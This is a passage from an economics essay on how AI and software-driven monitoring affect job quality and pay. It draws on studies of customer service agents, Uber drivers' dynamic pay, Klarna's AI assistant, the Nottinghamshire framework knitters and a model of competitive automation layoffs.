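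Work can get worse even when workers try just as hard. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba in early 2024. The company gave a random half of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Access raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points for the top fifth, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem.

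Ni and colleagues found little support for laziness as the explanation. The top agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest ones, and were no less selective about its suggestions. But they spent more time in other customers' chats, so each customer got less continuous attention and waited longer for a reply.

The experiment also shows why an employer may misjudge how careful its agents' work is. Across all agents, ratings rose, but the share of customers who came back within three days did not change. An employer that looked only at ratings would have concluded that service had improved, even though customers' problems were no more likely to stay solved.

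Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains went mainly to people who were good at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers, while others gained little or did worse. Cruces and colleagues also cite a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which AI advice helped those already doing well and hurt those who were not.

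*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. AI narrowed gaps between users where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. It widened those gaps or did harm where users had to decide which output to accept. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, similarly finds that gains are most consistent on structured tasks, and that results on ambiguous tasks depend more on the user's skill and strategy.

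The model represents this difference with q, the chance that minimum effort succeeds. Suppose unchecked AI drafts succeed only 30 percent of the time instead of 60. With the effort costs after AI and an outside option of $10, a careful reporter costs only $38, because a careless one would more often go unpaid. The newspaper makes $62 from the careful job and $18 from the minimum-effort job. Careful jobs are safest where unchecked AI often fails in ways the employer can see.

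### When the job is to check the AI

As AI becomes more reliable, q rises and employers must pay more to get careful work. With the same effort costs, the reporter's careful wage would be $260 if minimum effort succeeded 90 percent of the time, and $2,600 at 99 percent. A newspaper would not pay either wage for a $100 story and might reasonably accept a few errors, but a hospital may not be able to accept them.

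Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's analysis of this problem for people who check AI output. Someone who reviews answers that are almost always right gains little by paying attention. An organisation might therefore delay a better system, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

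Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This holds even if the employer checks a random sample or rewards average accuracy.

The proposed solution is to plant errors. The employer secretly makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus when the worker corrects it. In the simplest version, the chance that a worker catches any given error equals the share of tasks with planted errors times the bonus. If 5 percent of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10 units, workers catch half of all errors, however rare the AI's own errors are.

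This would make careful jobs profitable again, which weakens Fahn and colleagues' argument as it applies to jobs such as labelling images, where the employer can know the right answer in advance. An editor would find it much harder to test a reporter by planting a false lead in an investigation. Employers can also watch the work itself, but that changes the job in other ways.

Higher pay may not make workers more careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters working without AI were 68.9 percent accurate when offered a bonus for accuracy and 67.3 percent accurate without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among raters with AI assistance, the bonus did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the AI. If these results are typical, firms have even less reason to pay more in the hope of getting careful work.

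### When AI leaves people the work that needs care

AI could also make careful work easier. The experiments with Argentine adults, illustrators and Alibaba's agents all used tools much weaker than today's, and a newer system might find the documents and flag the doubtful claims. Suppose it cuts the reporter's cost of careful work to $12, with minimum work at $2. The newspaper then keeps the careful job and makes $75. But because care is easier, the newspaper no longer has to pay much of a premium for it. It needs to pay only $25, and the reporter nets $13, less than the $20 before AI.

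Reporters do better if AI makes their care more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole result. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. Labour income can then rise because automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable.

In a simple example, a lawyer has 10 hours to split between document review and strategy. The quality of each task is one tenth of the hours spent on it, and the quality of the case is the two multiplied together. With five hours on each, the case reaches 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent of the best possible quality. If a machine does the review at a quality of 0.6, the lawyer can spend all 10 hours on strategy, and the case reaches 60 percent. The lawyer's care also matters more, because halving the time on strategy would now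 lower the case's quality by 30 percentage points, compared with 12.5 before.

EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by Gans, gives other examples. A manager who spends less time on scheduling can prepare better for a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist freed from routine triage can spend longer on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence.

The same effect could make careful reporting the more profitable choice. If AI handles the routine parts of a story so well that a sound one is worth $140, the newspaper makes $75 with a careful reporter and $72 with a careless one, so it pays the $65 and the reporter nets $37. Fahn and colleagues accept that AI may raise the value of output at first, but they expect competition to remove the extra value as rivals copy the improvement, while care stays expensive.

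The hopeful case also requires employers to let workers keep the time AI saves. A hospital could instead give the radiologist twice as many scans, and a law firm could give the lawyer a second case. Even workers who keep the time may lack the motivation to use it well. Fortune (2025) describes experiments in which people who had used ChatGPT for one task felt less motivated on the next task, which they did without it. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less in charge of their work. A reporter who spends the morning approving AI drafts may therefore bring less energy to the afternoon's phone calls, even if the newspaper wants those calls and pays for them.

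## Monitoring, work pace and pay set by software

Employers that monitor their workers can avoid paying extra to get careful work, and software has made monitoring much cheaper. Closer monitoring can lower pay or speed up the work. Software can also set each worker's pay individually, using data it has recorded about them.

### What watching is worth to an employer

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how much a firm has to pay to get effort when it catches only some of the people who shirk. In a simple version, workers make the effort if:

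wage ≥ b + e/p

Here b is the outside option, e is the cost of effort to the worker, and p is the chance that the employer catches and dismisses someone who shirks. A worker who makes an effort nets the wage minus e. One who shirks saves e but has a chance p of getting b instead of the wage. The condition gives the lowest wage at which making an effort is at least as attractive as shirking.

Suppose b is $12 an hour and e is $3.

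| Chance of catching a shirker | Wage needed | Worker's rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $24 | $9 |
| 0.5 | $18 | $3 |
| 0.75 | $16 | $1 |
| 1 | $15 | $0 |

If software raises the chance of being caught from 0.5 to 1, the employer can cut the wage from $18 to $15. The worker then nets $12 after effort, the same as elsewhere, and no longer earns a rent. The employer could instead keep the wage at $18 and demand work that costs the worker $6 in effort. Better monitoring can therefore lead to faster work for the same pay.

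Some of this monitoring is wasteful. If software that costs $2 an hour per worker lets an employer cut pay by $3 an hour, the employer gains $1 and the worker loses $3, although the same work gets done. But people without jobs may benefit. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the high wages that prevent shirking also leave some people unemployed who would gladly work for less. Better monitoring lowers the wage needed to prevent shirking, so firms hire more people.

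The saving shrinks if workers dislike being watched. If the surveillance feels as bad as losing $1 an hour, and applicants know about it, the employer has to offer $16 to fill the job. Mistakes by the software also reduce the saving. Suppose it catches three quarters of shirkers but also gets a quarter of diligent workers dismissed. Working diligently then lowers the risk of dismissal by only 50 percentage points, and the employer has to pay $18 again.

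### Evidence from restaurants, call centres and warehouses

Alan Krueger's *Ownership, Agency, and Wages* (1991) found a pay gap of the kind this condition predicts. It compared fast-food restaurants run by a chain with those run by franchisees, who keep the profits and so have more reason to supervise closely. In the chain's own restaurants, assistant and shift managers earned about 9 percent more and full-time crew about 2 percent more. The two kinds of restaurant may have differed in other ways, and the small gap for crew suggests that closer supervision doesn't always lower pay much.

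People also respond differently to being watched. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a company varied how closely it checked its call-centre employees. Many cheated more when the company checked less, as the condition predicts. But many others did not change their behaviour, and the difference was related to how employees felt the company treated them in general. An employer that watches everyone may gain little from people who were already working honestly, and could lose some of their goodwill.

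Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, covering 23,461 people, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive one with stress (0.11). This is evidence against the idea that more monitoring usually produces more work. The effects could still be large in particular jobs, especially where software measures output well and managers act on the results.

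Warehouses are probably the most worrying case. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses had over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study that linked a faster pace of work to injuries, and said the company had rejected changes that might have slowed workers down. Amazon said the report was factually wrong and used selective, outdated evidence.

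A higher injury rate can have several causes, including the kind of goods a warehouse handles and how fully it records injuries. Monitoring does not injure workers directly, but it lets managers enforce a work rate for each person on each shift, which would be very hard for a few supervisors walking the floor.

### Working faster without being told to

Some people speed up when they get AI tools even though nobody is measuring them. Ranganathan and Ye studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Their article, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), reports that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of work and spread it over more of the day.

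The researchers observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 in-depth interviews. They saw product managers and designers start writing code, which added to the work of engineers, who had to review and often finish it. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks. They also ran several AI tasks at once and had to keep checking on them.

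Many employees enjoyed this at first. But as people saw their colleagues getting more done, they came to expect faster work from one another, and many felt more pressure than before they used AI. This resembles a race inside the firm. One employee may stand out by working through lunch, but if everyone does it, nobody stands out and they all lose their break.

Ranganathan and Ye's study is good evidence that work can intensify in this way, but weak evidence of how often it does, because it covered one company of enthusiastic users and had no comparison group. They warn of burnout and worse decisions, but their article gives no figures for either, or for how many hours people added.

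A larger study, *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), also found longer hours. It used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which people recorded how they spent a day. People in occupations more exposed to AI began to work longer hours and have less leisure. The effect was stronger where AI made monitoring more efficient, and where workers or firms faced more competition. But the diaries do not show whether the people who worked longer were using AI.

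For someone on a fixed salary, longer hours also lower hourly pay. A salary of $2,000 a week comes to $50 an hour for a 40-hour week but about $45 for a 44-hour week. Some employers also directly ask employees to work faster. Mateescu and colleagues cite executives at Meta who told employees to use AI to work "five times faster", even though studies of coding tools had found mixed or marginal gains.

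### The lowest pay each worker will accept

A firm that pays everyone the same rate has to pay enough to attract the last person it needs, so the others get more than they would have settled for. Suppose a ride-hailing company has three passengers, each paying £15, and the three available drivers would accept no less than £6, £8 and £10 for a trip. If the company has to offer one rate, it makes the most by paying £10 a trip, which leaves it £15 in total. The first two drivers together get £6 more than the least they would have accepted.

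If software can predict each driver's minimum, the company can pay £6, £8 and £10 and keep £21. The work and the fares are the same, but £6 that went to the drivers now goes to the company. Kala (2025) compares this to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer will pay.

Personal rates can also create work. If passengers paid only £13 each, a company with a single rate would earn the most by paying drivers £8 and serving two passengers. With personal rates, it would also pay the third driver £10 for a trip that would otherwise not have happened.

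Software can estimate the lowest pay a driver will accept from the driver's past decisions. If someone accepts trips at £10, £8 and £7 but refuses a similar one at £6.50, the minimum is probably close to £7. The TUC, Britain's union federation, describes dynamic pay as a system that continually tests what workers will accept. Drivers could refuse low offers to make their minimum look higher, but that is risky if they think refusals will lose them future trips.

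A competing app limits how low the offers can go. If it reliably pays £8 for a similar trip, even a driver who would once have taken £6 has no reason to accept less. Personalised pay is therefore most harmful to people with few good alternatives, and those who need the money most get the lowest offers.

Veena Dubal, a law professor, brought this practice to wide attention. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she drew on several years of research among gig workers to argue that it makes a stable income harder to earn. She writes that firms can vary pay in ways workers can't see and pay them "as little as the system determines that they may be willing to accept" (quoted in Pixel Envy, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy*). She also argues in the paper that the practice violates the spirit of equal pay for equal work.

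It is much harder to show that a company bases each worker's pay on what that worker will accept. The American public radio station WFDD (2023) describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. They saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly more. They could only guess why, and a single test like this cannot distinguish a personal rate from random variation or a price change between the two requests.

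### Uber drivers in Britain

Uber used to pay drivers in Britain by time and distance and take a fixed percentage of the fare. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, so the passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip. It had begun a similar change in several American cities by 2022, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022).

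*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used their legal right to request their data from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers. The researchers compared hourly pay in the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance.

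| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows imply that drivers were busy for about 60 percent of their available time before the change and 53 percent after it. If that share had stayed the same, pay for all available time would have fallen by only about 70 pence. Roughly four fifths of the £3.14 drop therefore came from more unpaid waiting rather than lower pay while driving.

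Longer waits could easily have another cause. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many newcomers, and an extra waiting driver costs the company nothing. The harm to drivers is just as real, but it looks more like premise 2, in which more people compete for the same work, than like software finding the lowest pay each driver will accept.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent. On some trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it lost money. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, on which drivers earned less per minute. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its own costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. But the £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was still 20 percent in 2020, so dynamic pricing cannot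 explain the whole increase.

Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar hourly pay beforehand, and the researchers found no clear difference in their experience or the hours they worked. The drivers who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

Pay also became unpredictable at first. The researchers built statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and time of day. Models based on 2022 data could not predict 2023 pay at all, so drivers' knowledge of which trips paid well may have become much less useful. Yet a model based on 2023 data accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in pay in 2024. This suggests that pay depended far more on the trip than on who was driving, although a cut of a few percent for particular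 drivers could be hard to detect among trips of very different lengths.

The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. The drivers were volunteers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to sign up. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false". It said drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip. It also said its average share had been stable for several years, and the study's own average supports this.

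Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Oxera, an economics consultancy, estimates that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and affected Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. The claimant paid for these estimates, and the British one starts about two years before Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, although the claimant says Uber began moving away from fixed rates in 2020.

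### How large is Uber's share in America?

The highest estimates come from Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who analysed about 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports that these drivers kept 80 to 85 percent of the fare in Uber's early years and about 60 percent after pay cuts in 2019. By 2026, Sherman put Uber's average share above 50 percent in many American cities. Data from three drivers can show how their own pay changed over a decade, but it is weak evidence about the whole country.

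Uber disputes the estimates and reports an average share of 21 percent for the third quarter of 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Part of the gap arises because Uber deducts insurance and fees owed to others before calculating its share. Suppose a passenger pays $20, the driver gets $9, and insurance and fees cost $7. Uber's share is $11, or 55 percent of the fare, if it includes insurance and fees, and $4, or 20 percent, if it excludes them, but the driver is paid $9 in both cases.

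Sherman also questioned those deductions. He compared 100 nearly identical 60-mile trips by one driver, for which Uber's reported insurance and operating costs ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, time and type of service did not explain the differences. Reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. Insurance for a given trip should not depend on the driver's pay, so this pattern is a good reason to distrust the reported costs. It does not show that the software worked out what that particular driver would accept, since Uber can keep more of a fare without doing that.

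The practice could spread beyond gig work. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* argues that many other firms have the same reasons to use personal pay, and that Uber could keep using it even if its drivers became employees. A newspaper, for example, could use software to offer each freelancer a different fee for the same kind of article, based on which offers they had accepted before. This would be harder with staff reporters on published pay scales, who can compare their wages.

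### Why many AI users like their jobs better

Surveys of people who use AI at work have found much more positive results. Marguerita Lane and colleagues surveyed 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries for the OECD's *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (2023). Of those who used AI, 63 percent said it had made their job more enjoyable. But more than half of the workers whose employers used AI to collect data about them or their work felt more pressure to perform.

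People may say they like a tool because they like new tools in general. Giuntella, König and Stella reduced this problem in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025) by following German workers from 2000 to 2020. They compared people in occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no sign that it had harmed well-being or mental health. Physical health may have improved slightly, especially among workers without a degree, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. When they instead used workers' own reports of their exposure to AI, they found small negative effects on satisfaction with life and work.

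These results make it unlikely that AI had made work worse for most people by 2020, but both datasets predate ChatGPT. They also mainly describe people who work with AI, whose experience may be very different from that of people managed by it. For example, a driver whose pay depends on undisclosed calculations has good reason to dislike the software, even if a bank analyst can like using AI to check figures.

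A job can also become more enjoyable while its prospects get worse. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an American survey in which 42 percent of workers who used AI on the job believed it would reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not use it.

### When monitoring helps the people being watched

Good workers can benefit when their employer sees more of what they do. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because the existing staff changed how they worked. Servers who sold more also earned more in tips, so honest ones could share in the gains. In the simple wage condition, by contrast, the employer captures everything that better monitoring saves.

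Monitoring can also open a job to people who lack formal credentials. Chicago's taxi drivers must take a two-week course and pass an exam, while Uber relies on basic checks and passenger ratings, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*. Drivers with low ratings receive a warning and links to advice. The economist Susan Athey says workers respond strongly to such feedback. This system helps passengers and new drivers, though driving better does not necessarily raise drivers' pay.

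Accurate records can also protect people from bad managers. In the earlier example, software caught three quarters of shirkers but also got a quarter of diligent workers dismissed. If a contract holds the wage at $18, a diligent worker nets $13.50 an hour on average, given the risk of falling back on the $12 outside option. That rises to $15 if better records end the mistaken dismissals. Records could also show that a manager gives the best shifts to friends, or blames one person for delays that another caused.

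Workers can use records this way only if they can see them. Uber's drivers could not compare their pay with passengers' fares in the app, and the company barred them from asking passengers about the fare. The drivers requested their data and pooled it to learn how the money was divided, which took two years of work with researchers. Drivers still see only the offer when they decide whether to accept a trip.

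## Why competing firms match each other's cost cuts

One firm can make its jobs worse without affecting the rest of its industry. Premise 4 is that competition makes other firms do the same. This can happen when customers can't tell that a cheaper product is also worse, or when most of the harm from each firm's cuts falls on its rivals. But firms also compete for workers, which gives them a reason to make jobs better.

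### When customers can't see quality

Suppose a newspaper with good jobs spends $10 a month per subscriber and produces a paper worth $15 a month to each subscriber. A newspaper with degraded jobs spends $8 and produces a paper worth $11. The first creates a gain of $5 a month per subscriber, and the second creates $3.

If readers can see the difference, the newspaper with good jobs wins. It can charge $11 and make a $1 profit while leaving readers $4 better off. Its rival can't match that even by selling at its cost of $8, because its paper is worth $11 to readers, which leaves them only $3 better off.

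If readers can't see the difference between two newspapers, they choose the cheaper one. Suppose every newspaper starts with good jobs and competition has pushed the price down to $10. One of them degrades its jobs, which lowers its cost to $8 per subscriber, and charges $9.50. It makes $1.50 per subscriber and takes readers from the others, which have to degrade their jobs too or go out of business. Competition then pushes the price down to $8. Publishers break even, as they did before, but readers gain only $3 instead of $5.

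This passes all three tests for a race to the bottom. The outcome is even worse if the $2 saving comes entirely out of reporters' rents, because reporters then lose $2 on top of the $2 that readers lose.

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with second-hand cars in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970). Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers offer even less. Unlike car owners, publishers choose the quality of what they sell, but readers who would pay almost $12 for a careful newspaper still have no reason to believe a publisher who promises one.

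Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can help. A brand name works if customers buy repeatedly and eventually notice bad quality. At a price of $11, a newspaper makes $1 a month per subscriber if it keeps good jobs, or $3 if it secretly degrades them. If readers would notice after a month and cancel, keeping good jobs is more profitable when readers would otherwise stay for more than three months. If they would take six months to notice, they would otherwise have to stay for more than 18 months for good jobs to be more profitable.

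For reputation to protect quality, a firm must also earn a profit margin, as Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler pointed out in 1981. If competition pushes the price down to $10, a newspaper with good jobs makes no profit, so it has none to lose by disappointing its readers. Strong price competition can therefore weaken one of the main protections for quality.

Certification is another possible remedy. If an independent inspection costs less than $2 a month per subscriber, a careful newspaper can pay for it and still offer readers a better deal than its rivals. But inspectors would probably check the articles rather than the jobs, so certification would protect reporters only as long as accurate articles required their care.

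AI may make quality harder to see, because a careless article can now be as fluent as a careful one. AI could also help readers judge quality if it were used to check articles against their sources. Sometimes, though, the cheaper newspaper is the better deal. If AI cut the cost of the degraded newspaper from $8 to $5, that newspaper would create a gain of $6 and beat the careful one even if readers could see the quality of both. Reporters would still lose, and giving readers better information would not help the reporters.

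### Cheap stockings in Nottinghamshire

In the early nineteenth century, English framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated machines called frames, complained about stockings called "cut-ups". Knitters made each of the better, "fully fashioned" stockings to shape in a single piece. For cut-ups, some hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters, used wide frames to produce large amounts of cheap material, which they had cut and sewn into stockings.

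The Luddites, the workers who smashed such machines, had two main grievances in Nottinghamshire, according to the historian Binfield (2004). They objected to cut-ups, which were a worse product, and to the employment of "colts", less skilled workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In March 1811 the knitters tried to negotiate higher wages and an end to cut-ups. When the talks failed, workers broke 63 frames in the village of Arnold, and they had broken more than 800 by the end of the riots in 1812, according to the local history site Knitting Together.

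According to a history leaflet from the University of Nottingham, sellers passed off cut-ups as the better kind, so at least some buyers probably didn't know what they were getting. Binfield writes that inferior goods damaged the trade's reputation. A hosier who sold bad stockings kept all the savings but shared the damage to the reputation of Nottingham stockings with hosiers who sold good ones.

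The knitters took their case to Parliament. A witness named Blackner told a committee that his branch of the trade had shrunk from 500 frames in 1795 to "one or two" in 1812, and he called for a ban on making stockings as cut-ups, according to the website Luddite Bicentenary (2012). The committee had heard mostly from one side, and after hearing from the hosiers it recommended dropping some of the hosiery clauses from the knitters' bill, according to the site's *16th July 1812* (2012). It still supported rules for lace, partly because it expected better quality to increase sales.

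The House of Lords rejected the bill on 24 July 1812. In the debate, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012), the Earl of Lauderdale said that the article the bill would ban was in great demand at home and abroad. He compared the ban to outlawing worsted stockings on the assumption that everybody would wear silk. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the Lords used much the same argument against another bill in 1819.

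Lauderdale's argument is reasonable if buyers knew what cut-ups were and preferred to pay less, but weaker if they thought they were getting the better kind. A rule that made sellers label their stockings honestly would have helped the mistaken buyers without taking cheap stockings away from those who wanted them.

The knitters also suffered because war had closed foreign markets, food was expensive, and men had begun to wear trousers instead of breeches and stockings. Binfield does not consider machines the main threat to textile workers. Cut-ups may have made matters worse, but much of the fall in knitters' pay could have happened without them.

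### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is a useful comparison with the hosiers because customers usually find out quickly whether a customer service agent has solved their problem.

Klarna (2024) announced in February that its AI assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two thirds of its customer service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and got their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year. Shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance fell sharply after the announcement, so investors evidently expected other companies to follow.

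Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, reconsidered the company's AI cost-cutting plan in May 2025. He told Bloomberg, in an interview reprinted as The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person.

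The new jobs were very different from permanent employment. Siemiatkowski called the arrangement "an Uber type of setup", in which people log in and work remotely. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new agents were freelancers who could choose their own schedules. Their pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna started with two agents and hoped to attract students and people in rural areas. It wanted freelancers to eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outside companies. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first".

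Klarna kept its savings. By the third quarter of 2025, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2025). Customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. But the number of active users had grown by 32 percent, so the cost per user had fallen by about 10 percent.

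Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and poor help with complicated questions. She expected AI to handle the simple questions and people to handle the rest. Siemiatkowski later described a similar division in a podcast interview reported by CX Dive, calling AI service the "cheap customer service" that everyone gets and human contact a "VIP experience". By then Klarna was recruiting its own customers as agents. He said that no outsourced agents had lost their jobs, because their employers had moved them to other work.

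Klarna's experience suggests that competition doesn't always force firms to keep a cheaper service once customers notice it is worse. But customers judge the answer they get, and few know what kind of contract the agent has, so they can push a company to bring back human agents without pushing it to offer those agents secure jobs. The Greek newspaper To Vima describes Klarna's new staff as a growing pool of gig workers who handle the more complex questions.

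Firms sometimes copy each other even when it isn't profitable. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which 64 percent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return. A firm that degrades jobs in the mistaken belief that this will save money is not in a true race, because it can correct the mistake on its own.

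### A race in layoffs

Firms can also be caught in a race to automate that doesn't depend on quality. Workers are customers too, so each firm that replaces its staff leaves people with less money to spend on other firms' products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this can lead firms to automate so much that their own profits fall.

Their model has N identical firms in one industry. Each chooses what share of its jobs to automate, and four quantities affect the choice:

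- s is what the firm saves by automating a job, which is the wage w minus the cost of AI, c.
- ℓ is the spending that the industry loses when a worker loses their job. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits.
- N matters because the firms divide the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates a job keeps all of s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending, and its rivals bear the rest.
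- k measures how quickly automation gets harder, since firms automate the easiest jobs first.

Each firm keeps automating until the next job would cost more to automate than it saves. It therefore automates this share of its jobs:

(s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could agree to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of the lost spending and choose a lower share:

(s − ℓ)/k

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3, k is 1 and there are 10 firms. The saving s is then 0.7 and the lost spending ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 66.5 percent of its jobs, although 35 percent would be best for all of them.

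| | Change in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Change in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| All firms automate 35% | +6.1% | −24.5% |
| All firms automate 66.5% | +1.2% | −46.6% |
| One firm automates 35%, the others 66.5% | −3.8% for that firm | −44.3% |

The firms lose most of their possible gain, but a firm that holds back alone does worse. It still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it saves less on wages. Each firm therefore does best by automating 66.5 percent whatever the others do, even if all of them foresee the result. More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate only 35 percent, and two competing firms would each automate 52.5 percent.

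In the basic model, firms cut the number of jobs but don't make the remaining jobs worse. People who keep their jobs earn the same wage for the same work, and AI does the automated work as well as the workers it replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the case where layoffs lower wages. Automation then saves less, so firms automate less, but still more than would be best for them.

They find that several popular policies would not solve the problem:

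- A universal basic income gives people more to spend, but it doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more job.
- A tax on profits doesn't change the choice either. If the government takes 20 percent, the firm keeps 80 percent of the savings and bears 80 percent of its share of the lost revenue, so the same level of automation is still best.
- Retraining and profit-sharing help, but only partly. If displaced workers recovered 80 percent of their lost wages instead of 30 percent, the gap between the two rates would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 9.
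- Severance pay won through bargaining also narrows the gap. An agreement between firms could close it only if every firm joined, and each firm would gain by breaking it. If five of the 10 firms formed a group and kept their promises, they would still automate 52.5 percent of their jobs.

The policy that works in the model is a tax on each automated job, equal to the spending that other firms lose as a result. In the example, the tax is 31.5 percent of the wage and reduces automation to 35 percent.

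The size of the problem depends heavily on λ. The example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, but reporters certainly spend less than that on newspapers. If they spent 1 percent, the gap would be only about 0.6 percentage points. The argument is more plausible for the whole economy, where firms collectively depend on workers' spending, though governments and central banks have other ways to support overall spending. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and it leaves out the extra sales that lower prices can bring.

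Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs were not yet large enough to make the effect easy to detect. They suggest looking for industries with many competing firms where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits.

The same reasoning can apply to job quality when firms hire from the same pool of experienced workers. If one of 10 newspapers stops training beginners, it saves the full cost but bears only about a tenth of the later shortage.

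### Competition for workers

The main objection to premise 4 is that firms compete for workers as well as customers. Suppose a reporter's work is worth $40 an hour to any of several newspapers, and one of them pays $30. A rival can offer $32 and still make $8 an hour. The first newspaper can then offer $34, and the bidding continues until pay is close to $40. If AI makes the reporter's work worth $50, the same process pushes pay towards $50.

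Competition for workers also protects other parts of job quality. If workers can easily leave, a firm has to pay them more to accept a faster pace, just as it does for surveillance they dislike. It then gains nothing from changes that hurt workers more than they help the firm.

A firm can usually make a job somewhat worse without losing all its workers. Suppose a cut saves $2 an hour, or $4,000 a year for each full-time worker, and replacing someone who quits costs $10,000. A firm with 100 workers saves $400,000 a year, so it comes out ahead if the cut causes fewer than 40 extra people to quit each year. If an AI tool shortens training and lowers the cost of replacing someone to $4,000, that threshold rises to 100. Expertise-levelling tools can therefore weaken the protection workers get from firms competing to employ them.

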